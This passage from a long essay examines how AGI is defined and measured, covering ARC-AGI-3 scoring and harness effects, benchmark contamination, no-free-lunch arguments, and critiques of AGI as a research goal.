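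This suggests that there is something to measure in LLMs besides size, but it doesn't show that their abilities divide up as human ones do. A link with size also doesn't prove that the general factor is spurious. Children get better at reasoning as they age, and greater size may likewise make models more capable across the board. We would expect benchmarks to correlate whether the general factor is real or spurious, so we can't use the correlations to decide between the two.

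The AGI Score relies on a theory of human abilities, and Freiesleben explains how to test whether such a theory applies to LLMs. Researchers would predict which abilities should correlate, test many models on all of them, and compare the results with the prediction. A model that is excellent at reasoning and poor at working memory doesn't fit the human pattern. GPT-5 shows this mismatch to a degree, scoring higher on reasoning than on working memory. When theory and data conflict, either the tests are bad or the theory doesn't apply to LLMs, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. But one odd profile can't refute a correlation. That would require scores for many models, and so far only two have official scores.

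Even between LLMs, the same total score can reflect different abilities. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If one model gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry, and another gets the reverse, the first scores 84% over the two subjects together and the second 56%. Nobody has given a reason to count law nearly six times as much as chemistry when measuring intelligence.

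Test scores are also an unreliable guide to how a machine will behave outside the test. OpenAI published GPT-4's results on professional exams alongside human results, and LLMs that can pass a bar exam attracted wide publicity. A judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers who had cited fake cases generated by AI. This anecdote illustrates the problem, because a bar exam doesn't need to test whether candidates invent cases when people who know enough law to pass seldom do.

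### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

The score also depends on the test conditions, and ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example. In this benchmark, a system plays simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares without being told the rules or the aim. It has to experiment to learn what its actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

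ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. The benchmark's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score for each level as the square of the human baseline divided by the system's number of actions. If the baseline is 20 actions and the system needs 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A score of 100% is therefore above the average tester's performance, since half of the people who finished a level needed at least the median number of actions and others never finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

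ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games with two sets of connecting software, at six settings for how much the model reasons. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, called the provider adapter, OpenAI's system also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
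|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings. At the "high" setting, the gap is 45 points. Effort makes a large difference in the standard set-up but almost none when the model keeps its reasoning. A likely explanation is that in the standard set-up the model must work out much of the game again before each move, so extra thinking helps each time. If so, the 62.7% score reflects a mixture of the model's ability to learn new rules and its ability to write good notes.

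OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The experiment supports OpenAI's conclusion that benchmarks also measure "less visible choices" about software and settings, although the company has an obvious interest in drawing it.

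Other software raised the same model's score much further, to 95.35%, without changing the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They also reran, at a higher effort setting, any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, but it could not plausibly account for a rise of more than 80 points.

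ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it treats all companies' models alike, and because a future AGI should, in ARC Prize's view, be able to solve the games this way. That makes sense for comparing models with each other, but letting them keep their reasoning seems fairer for comparing them with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The choice also affects which model comes first. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

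The choice to count actions also affects the comparison. With its reasoning kept, Astra at maximum effort used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. People would have been well ahead if the benchmark had scored cost.

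ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only a small part of that ability, because they are short and self-contained, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, where nothing checks the answer. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark in the series. The previous year's winning entry had scored 24.03% on the private puzzles. Leading LLMs are thousands of times larger than Faisal's model, so a system can evidently do fairly well on these puzzles without having broad ability.

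### When a tool counts as memory

In the standard set-up, Astra depends on its notes, which Hendrycks and colleagues would not count as long-term memory. They object to "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness. One is putting a whole project's files into the model's input each time because it can't remember them from yesterday. Another is having the model search for facts because it can't reliably recall what it learnt in training.

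It is hard to say what makes something a tool rather than part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. An add-on that changes the weights would then count as part of the system, while one that stores text wouldn't, even if both led to the same answers. That distinction depends on inner workings, which a behavioural definition is supposed to leave out. ARC Prize's tests include an even harder case. In a set-up that let Astra run code, it played a maze game with guards and, during the game, wrote its own programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols. It isn't obvious whether the credit should go to Astra or to the programs. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players couldn't run code and didn't even have a scratch pad.

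Psychologists take away people's notebooks when testing their memory because they want to know what people will remember without them. An AI system may always have access to its notes, so there is less reason to test it without them.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a practical argument against relying on very long inputs, which take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and, in their view, won't work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. The last claim is a prediction about behaviour, so testers can check it without a rule about tools. They could let a system work on a project for a month, keeping any notes, and then ask it to apply a correction made in the first week. If the notes are a poor substitute for memory, the system will fail. If it does as well as a human colleague, that would support Brockman's view that where a system keeps its memory is a detail.

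### Training on test material

A test score means little if the test-taker has already seen the answers. Freiesleben notes that LLMs' training data may contain many published psychological test questions, so a test of reasoning can become a test of recall. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a particular problem for human tests because their publishers designed them for people, who read far less text than LLMs are trained on.

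Rewording the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, is only a rough check. In studies that Kearns reviews, paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem could alter a model's score drastically. A large drop suggests that the model had learnt the wording, though it could also mean that the model is easily confused.

Hidden questions are a stronger safeguard. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports top scores only on puzzles it hasn't published. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own tests, and 55 kept for competitions, according to *Schema* (2026). In the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the organisers' hidden ones. The gap may be a sign of contamination, or the public games may be easier.

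Hiding the games prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but not from practising on similar games. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions only from the start of the game, so a system that had trained on thousands of similar games would get the same credit as one that had never seen one. Only the second would have learnt as quickly as the score implies. Sühr and colleagues mention training every model on the same type of task before comparing them as a possible remedy. That would make comparisons between models fairer, but wouldn't help compare models with people.

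### Scores as diagnosis

Defenders of these tests can reply that scores are useful even if they don't measure a human trait. Hendrycks and colleagues call their framework a "diagnostic tool". Engineers can see from GPT-5's zero for storing memories what is missing, and they can try to fix it without deciding whether a machine's memory is the same thing as a person's.

Sühr and colleagues accept a similar defence of benchmarks as a way to rank models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same, so a benchmark can show which of two methods is better even if its accuracy figures mean little. However, the ranking is stable only among models trained on the same data. People and LLMs have learnt from very different things, so an LLM that beats people on one test may lose to them on a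 similar one.

The diagnostic reply works well for individual tasks, but it isn't enough for a definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they investigate whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have", where CHC is the theory of human abilities behind their list. An adult who passed all their tests could also do thousands of things the tests leave out, but we don't know whether an AI that scored 100% could. Tests made of real work, like the Remote Labor Index, depend less on inferring underlying abilities, because a client who wants an animation cares about the animation and not about any trait behind it. However, success at animation is little evidence that an AI can do other jobs.

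A diagnosis of what a model lacks can also be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues regard missing long-term memory as perhaps the most important bottleneck in current systems. If they are right, a model that gains such a memory should improve markedly on long projects, even those that don't test memory directly. If its memory score rose but its other work did not improve, that would suggest that long-term memory, as a category, explains much less about machines than about people.

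## Whether "general" names a real property

Most definitions of AGI treat human beings as the model of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejected this on a podcast in December 2025, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and saying that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argued more fully in February 2026 that humans are specialists, so an AI that matched them would not be general either, and that no machine could be good at everything.

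### Humans as specialists

People call humans general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning a trip, walking and recognising objects. People can also specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because we take the things people do, call them "general", and then find that people can do them. In their view, evolution made us good at what mattered for survival. This would explain why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess turned out to be much easier for computers.

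Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest chess player of all time, but it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. But this shows a limit on how well people play, not on the range of things they can learn. Millions of people have learnt chess, although humans did not evolve to play it. Echolocation, another of their examples, is closer to a real gap in human abilities, though some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues.

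François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, gave better evidence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People quickly find a near-optimal answer when asked for the shortest route through a small number of points. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks are equally easy to explain, so the difference probably arises because people solve them with perceptual skills that evolved for getting around. People are also very good at fitting two-dimensional shapes together, worse with three-dimensional ones, and almost unable to do it in four dimensions.

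Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who do well at one sport tend to do well at others, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but that doesn't mean a fit person could survive on Venus. Still, bodies that evolved for running on the savanna can also climb Everest and play basketball. Human abilities are therefore "general" in a limited sense. They extend far beyond what evolution selected for, but cover only a small part of what is possible.

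### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues don't accept this limited sense. They say a definition of AGI must be feasible, meaning that a system could meet it in principle. It must be internally consistent, so that anything that meets it really is general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They conclude that every leading definition fails at least one of these tests.

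| Definition | Verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Finite resources can't produce strong ability in every computable environment |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | It requires performance, not adaptation, which again takes too many resources |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
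| Hassabis: almost any cognitive task humans can do | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks, and only mental ones |
| Chollet: acquiring skills efficiently | Not consistent | He admits that humans are general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The charter's wording appears a second time in their table, wrongly credited to Morris and colleagues, with the verdict "not consistent".

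If "general" means "without exception", no definition can pass both tests, because one that covers everything computable fails as infeasible and one that covers less fails as inconsistent. But the word rarely means that. We call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat every illness. All the "not consistent" verdicts would disappear if the definitions used the name "human-level AI" instead. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and reply that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe that humans are general may settle for imitating them. That is a reasonable worry about goals, but it doesn't make the definitions inconsistent.

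The claim that Morris and colleagues' definition is "not feasible" is also doubtful. Skilled adults with finite brains already do every task in that definition, so at worst a machine could contain a separate specialist system for each one. Such a machine might be very expensive, but nothing makes it impossible in principle. Legg and Hutter's formula ranks agents and has no pass mark, so a system can get a useful score without excelling in every environment.

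### What a brain could learn in principle

Demis Hassabis replied on X to LeCun's podcast remarks, writing that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well in every computable environment. According to The Decoder, Hassabis said that a general system is one whose architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both human brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation with unlimited time and memory. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he thought it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

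Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of ten yes/no inputs has to cover 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. There are therefore 2^1,024 possible rules, or about 10^308, and nobody could learn more than a minuscule fraction of them in a lifetime.

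The share of all possible yes-or-no rules that a system can handle is a poor measure of its generality. Almost all of those rules are random lists of yeses and noes with no pattern to learn. A thermostat, a chess program and a human being can each handle a share so close to zero that the measure barely distinguishes them.

Hassabis's criterion, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program, but nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Hassabis's claim about learning requires a system to discover the right program from experience, which is much harder than running one it has been given. Hassabis himself doesn't treat an architecture's potential as enough for AGI. In January 2026, a month after calling today's models approximate Turing machines, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

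### What the no free lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. The usual summary is that no learning method is best for every problem. In one version, all methods do equally well on unseen cases, averaged over all possible problems.

The smallest example has two inputs, A and B, each with the answer yes or no, so four rules are possible. A learner sees the answer for A and has to guess the answer for B.

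| Rule | Answer for A | Answer for B | Probability if all rules are equally likely | Probability in a structured world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Always no | No | No | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Yes, then no | Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| No, then yes | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Suppose the answer for A is yes. This leaves two rules, "always yes" and "yes, then no". If all four rules were equally likely to begin with, the answer for B would be yes half the time, so no strategy could do better than 50%. In the structured world, the chance that B is also yes is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The same calculation applies if the answer for A is no, so a learner that always guesses "same as before" is right 80% of the time.

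The theorem therefore rules out an advantage only when all problems are weighted equally, so broad ability remains possible in a world where some patterns are more common than others. The learner still needs an assumption that suits its world, since guessing "same as before" would be right only 20% of the time if the probabilities were reversed. Chollet draws this lesson from the theorem, noting that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment. He regards the assumptions people are born with as the source of their ability to learn.

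Experiments can test whether real problems have enough in common for one learner to handle many of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do. Nearly all possible datasets are patternless, so weighting them equally gives most of the weight to noise, whereas real data usually have a short description. To test whether learners can exploit this, they converted tables of data on matters such as airline delays and clicks into images, with one pixel per column, and trained a small network designed for computer vision on them. The images looked nothing like photographs, but the network still learnt patterns that held for new cases.

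They also measured the probability that GPT-3, an early LLM, assigned to various sequences of numbers. The probability fell exponentially as the formula behind the sequence became more complicated, and larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias towards simple sequences. Even untrained versions of GPT-2, with random settings, tended to produce simple sequences. Legg and Hutter built a similar bias towards simplicity into their formula.

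Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the paper, argued against LeCun in an exchange in July 2026. They had already disagreed in print about the theorem. LeCun and his co-authors use it to argue for specialised systems, while Wilson and his co-authors say that it "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models. Wilson is right about this, but his paper's experiments don't settle the larger dispute. The researchers trained the vision network separately on each table, so they showed that one *method* suits many problems, not that one trained system can be good at all of them.

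The same paper also counts against part of Hassabis's reply. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, can do only a limited amount of computation on each input and have limited room for working through a problem in steps, so transformers are not full Turing machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument about energy, which they present as a restatement of the theorem. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This is a separate claim, because the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. It also assumes that the system divides its energy equally. A system could use half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after that, and so on without exceeding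 its total. The tasks also don't have to compete, since learning arithmetic helps with both physics and bookkeeping.

Abilities do sometimes compete. Goldfeder and colleagues cite research showing that training a network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. They also point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier systems because its designers concentrated on that one problem. They expect that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse on proteins than a specialist. This may often be true, but a system can be second best at many things and still be general. Breadth doesn't always prevent excellence either, since Alpöge found his November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which people also use for everyday writing and programming.

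They make one exception, for a system that is internally specialised, such as a model that sends different requests to different parts of itself. Under a behavioural definition, this exception undermines most of the argument, because a machine that passes requests to a thousand internal specialists behaves broadly if they all do good work, whatever its design. Goldblum and colleagues add that choosing the right specialist need not be hard. They calculate that a system could pick from 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 examples, and that the winner's error rate on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

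### From doing to learning

Chollet wanted to avoid lists of tasks, because developers can "buy" skill at any known task without producing intelligence. They can build in the answers or supply enormous amounts of practice. He imagines a program that stores millions of situations from a video game with the right move for each, and responds to a new situation by finding the closest stored one. With enough examples, it could play any game well. The program resembles Block's conversation table but is more practical, because it can handle situations slightly different from the ones it has stored.

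His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a chosen scope of tasks. Leaving out some weights, his formula gives each task a value of

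difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

and averages the values over the scope.

- Difficulty of generalising is how far the new situations differ from those the system has practised on.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with.
- Experience is the information it gets from practice.

As an invented example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.2 units of experience, so its value is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs 1.1 units, so its value is 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. The first system counts as four times as intelligent on this task, although both would get the same mark on an ordinary exam.

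Chollet's definition accounts for skill that comes from built-in knowledge or training data, but it still leaves the problem of what "general" covers. The no free lunch theorem is about learners, so a system that could learn anything equally well is no more possible than one that could do anything. Chollet accepts this. He calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, and limits the scope to human tasks because they are the only ones we know how to assess. Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling this general, but they also have to choose a scope. Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, covers human tasks plus others that have "utility", which they don't define.

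A learning-based definition does have the advantage that nobody has to list every job the system may be asked to do, because a fast learner can also take on work that doesn't exist yet. Testers only need a fair sample of unfamiliar tasks. Choosing that sample takes judgement, but less than drawing up a complete list.

It is less clear that intelligence is only efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. LeCun is closer to Chollet. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he suggests that current LLMs are not intelligent, because intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without any prior training. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 counts against him if he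 means training on the particular problem. If he means any training at all, people would fail too, since they bring years of experience to every new problem.

### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to settle by proof whether a system can be general in an absolute sense. The paper writes the claim that a system is AGI as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ gives the probability of meeting each task, Π scores performance, and B is a budget of time, memory, computing power and tools. To count as AGI, the system must satisfy nine conditions. Five are breadth, adapting to a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills, and robustness to small changes. The others are autonomy, making good use of tools, knowing how likely it is to succeed, and keeping to constraints.

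Majumdar's central result is that the same system can be AGI under one mix of tasks and fail under another. The proof compares a mix containing only one task that the system does well with a mix containing only one that it does badly. This is an odd way to treat generality, since a system can then pass the breadth condition on a single task. The proof also doesn't check conditions such as benefiting from earlier tasks. But the basic point needs little proof, since a system that is good at law and bad at chemistry will do better on a test that is mostly law.

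The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI. The theorem doesn't show this. It assumes that the system fails at least one task, and it requires a shift larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition allows failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 2%. The system would fail the breadth condition only if more than 8% of the total probability moved from tasks it can do to tasks it can't. An arbitrarily small change is enough only when a system is already at the limit.

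Another theorem limits how far performance on new tasks can differ from performance on practice tasks. If a system has practised on n tasks and its final state contains I units of information about them, the average gap is at most √(2I/n). With I = 4 and n = 800, for example, the gap is at most √(8/800) = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Majumdar concludes that when I is small, good results can't reliably certify broad ability. The formula implies the opposite, because a small I makes the gap small and the results more trustworthy. It also applies only to new tasks from the same mix as the practice tasks, so it can't rule out transfer to different kinds of task. The proof of a further theorem, that universal robustness is impossible, works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

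The most ambitious result is that no program, including the AI itself, can always decide correctly whether a system is AGI. Majumdar derives it from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But the theorem covers programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's systems must stay within a fixed budget. If a program must stop within a certain time, it can read only a limited amount of input, so a tester could in principle try every input. This would be hopelessly slow, but not impossible. Even if the result held, it would only rule out a method that never makes a mistake about any system, and people who test a particular model usually want strong evidence rather than certainty.

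Anyone who calls a system AGI should still specify the tasks, how often each comes up, the scoring rule and the resources. Majumdar goes further and calls forecasts of AGI's arrival "category errors" if they leave these out, which is too harsh. "Tall" also means nothing without a comparison, but people use it successfully because the context usually supplies one, and a forecaster can always name the tasks when asked.

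### Breadth and level as separate dimensions

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think that generality is real and that machines already have it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they compared the LLMs of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it for many purposes, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. They argued that LLMs had likewise crossed the line between narrow and general, even though the models made up court cases and got simple sums wrong.

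They listed five respects in which LLMs were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they did, the kinds of data they handled (such as text and images), the languages they used, and their ability to follow new instructions. The last matters most to the argument. Engineers choose a narrow system's tasks in advance, even if they train it on fifty tasks instead of one. After reading a description or a few examples, an LLM can take on a task its designers never thought of. They illustrated this with an invented word, "equiantonyms", for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and suggested asking a model for more.

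Agüera y Arcas later told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar. He accepts that language and reasoning can be separated in people, since some who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he says the two are not so cleanly separated in LLMs.

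Marcus (2023) rejected Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about a week after their essay appeared. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* placed it in a long line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently thought a summer would be enough to solve computer vision. But past mistakes don't show that this claim was wrong, and the distinction between breadth and level explains much of the disagreement. A model's errors are evidence about its level, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already admitted was low in places.

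It also answers the chess example. Carlsen's defeats by computers show the level of human chess. His breadth lies in being able to read, drive and learn a language as well. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limit the breadth they claim for LLMs to information tasks that humans can do, that people can pose and answer in ordinary language, and that have measurable results.

The two dimensions are not fully independent, though, because a system has to reach some minimum level before a task counts as one it can do. A program that answered every request with nonsense would not be general. Suppose system X scores 0.95 on three tasks and 0.2 on seven others, while system Y scores 0.5 on all ten. If the minimum is 0.4, X can do three tasks and Y can do ten. If the minimum is 0.6, X can still do three, but Y can do none. Which system is more general therefore depends on the minimum, but Agüera y Arcas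 and Norvig say only that LLMs perform "competently".

Some comparisons don't depend on that choice. If one system does every task at least as well as another, it is at least as general wherever we set the minimum. On the AGI Score, for example, GPT-5 got at least as many points as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and more on seven. Deep Blue and the first version of ChatGPT can't be ranked this way, because Deep Blue played much better chess and ChatGPT did almost everything else better. Most people would still call ChatGPT more general, and they would be right for almost any list of tasks drawn up without these two systems in mind.

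## How the goal of AGI affects research

Even if AGI had a clear definition, it could still be a poor research goal. In a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that it is one. (A position paper argues for a view and need not report new experiments.) The sixteen authors work at universities, non-profit groups and companies including Google and Hugging Face. They identify six "traps" that get in the way of choosing good goals, and claim that pursuing AGI makes each trap worse, though not that AGI created them.

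### The six traps

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they share a word and assume that they share a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term AGI hides disagreement, so nobody argues about what to build. They think open disagreement may be useful, as with privacy, where differing views let the idea adapt to new technology. Their co-author Salvaggio illustrates the problem in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) with a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They began with AI that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. They then retreated to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and ended with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this last definition could apply to a calculator.

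Critics also argue that the goal of AGI "supercharges" bad science, because nobody can properly test progress towards an unspecified target. Researchers may describe what a model does too loosely, as when one team described linking objects to their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination". They may also confuse engineering, which tests whether a system works, with science, which tests whether it works for the expected reason. Salvaggio compares this to a bridge that bears weight, which solves the engineering problem but doesn't confirm a theory that bridges understand gravity.

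Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that researchers often present exploratory work as if they had set out to confirm a hypothesis. Readers who see only the successful tests will then think the evidence is much stronger than it is, because some tests succeed by chance. If a new method makes no real difference but each test has a 5% chance of looking like a success, a researcher who runs 20 independent tests has a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance of getting at least one success to report. A vague goal makes the problem worse, since almost any success can count as a step towards AGI.

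"Presuming value-neutrality" means presenting a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical choices. Calling an ability intelligent usually implies that it is worth having, and people disagree about which abilities are. One of the paper's examples is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter define without examining the values behind their definition. The criticism is only partly fair, because someone can use their formula to rank machines without wanting anyone to build the highest-scoring one. But a field that aims for a high score is making a choice about values, since the money and people could have gone to something else.

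In a "goal lottery", researchers pursue goals because of luck or incentives, whether or not those goals have much merit. The name follows Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", her argument that neural networks came back in the 2010s largely because chips that suited them were widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main example of a goal lottery is OpenAI's charter, which emphasises economic value. They are even wary of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which they think were meant to make research more varied but have become another race for the top score, encouraged by the press.

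Developers build up "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, much as programmers build up "technical debt" by taking shortcuts that will be harder to fix later. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, such as handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data, and coping with tasks absent from training. The safety of a system also becomes harder to check. A manufacturer can test brakes under the conditions in which people drive, but nobody can list the normal conditions for a system advertised as able to act in any environment. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that companies train models on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and call the mixture "general" without examining what is in it. Salvaggio's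 example, which is about society more than engineering, is that some experts are willing to use more energy now in the hope that AGI will tell us how to solve the climate crisis.

The last trap is "normalized exclusion", in which experts from other fields and the people AI will affect have little say in its goals. The paper argues that AGI makes this worse because its proponents promise systems that will serve nearly everyone and replace experts in many fields, while only a few companies can afford the computing power to build them. It also cites a reported agreement that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little input, even though most versions of AGI would transform work. He adds that students rarely train for a career in something they think impossible or undesirable, so the people who work on AGI mostly believe in it already.

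### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and involve more people in choosing them. If a goal is vague, developers can exploit the difference between what they mean by it and what outsiders think they mean. Pursuing many goals would mean dividing computing power among different projects instead of using most of it for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that people sometimes need a single shared goal, as they may when responding to climate change, but don't think a research field should start by assuming it needs one. They want the people choosing the goals to include users, experts in other subjects, and the workers who label training data.

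A field with many goals should presumably have room for some people to pursue AGI. This is compatible with the paper's title, which is only against treating AGI as *the* north-star goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that many accounts of AGI were surprisingly thoughtful.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues then consider the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. Their main example is "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, which separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. Morris and colleagues also compare their levels to the standards for self-driving cars. Society could tie such standards to specific dangers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they "cannot rule out" work that would ease the traps while keeping AGI as the goal. They expect people to keep disagreeing about the definition, and don't claim to know every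 form it could take.

They still reject this view, for three reasons. People who want AGI as a north star often want a single vision to unite the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. People also attach so many hopes and fears to the words "intelligence" and "generality" that even a careful definition would feed hype, which companies and others could use to ask for more power and resources. Finally, if the field needs one overarching goal, they think it should be to support and benefit people.

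The argument that pursuing AGI conflicts with having many goals will only persuade readers who already accept that the field should have many goals. A defender of AGI could also treat it as a distant aim with specific goals along the way, just as a plan to land on the moon includes designing an engine and a heat shield.

The argument about hype is stronger, because people could still ignore a better definition. In the interview with Hendrix in March 2025, Mitchell predicted that people would declare AGI achieved, if only because so much money had gone into it. Brockman and Huang made their announcements eighteen months later, and neither used any of the several careful definitions that existed by then. The announcements don't prove that Mitchell was right about the motive, since anyone who expected rapid progress could have made the same prediction.

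The proposed replacement goal has the same weakness as AGI. Almost everyone supports benefiting people, but they disagree about which benefits matter most and who should get them. OpenAI already says its mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, so it could adopt the new goal without changing anything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to established ways of checking whether a technology meets people's needs, and to democratic debate about the common good. These could well help, but they would help just as much without an overarching goal.

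### Which problems belong to AGI
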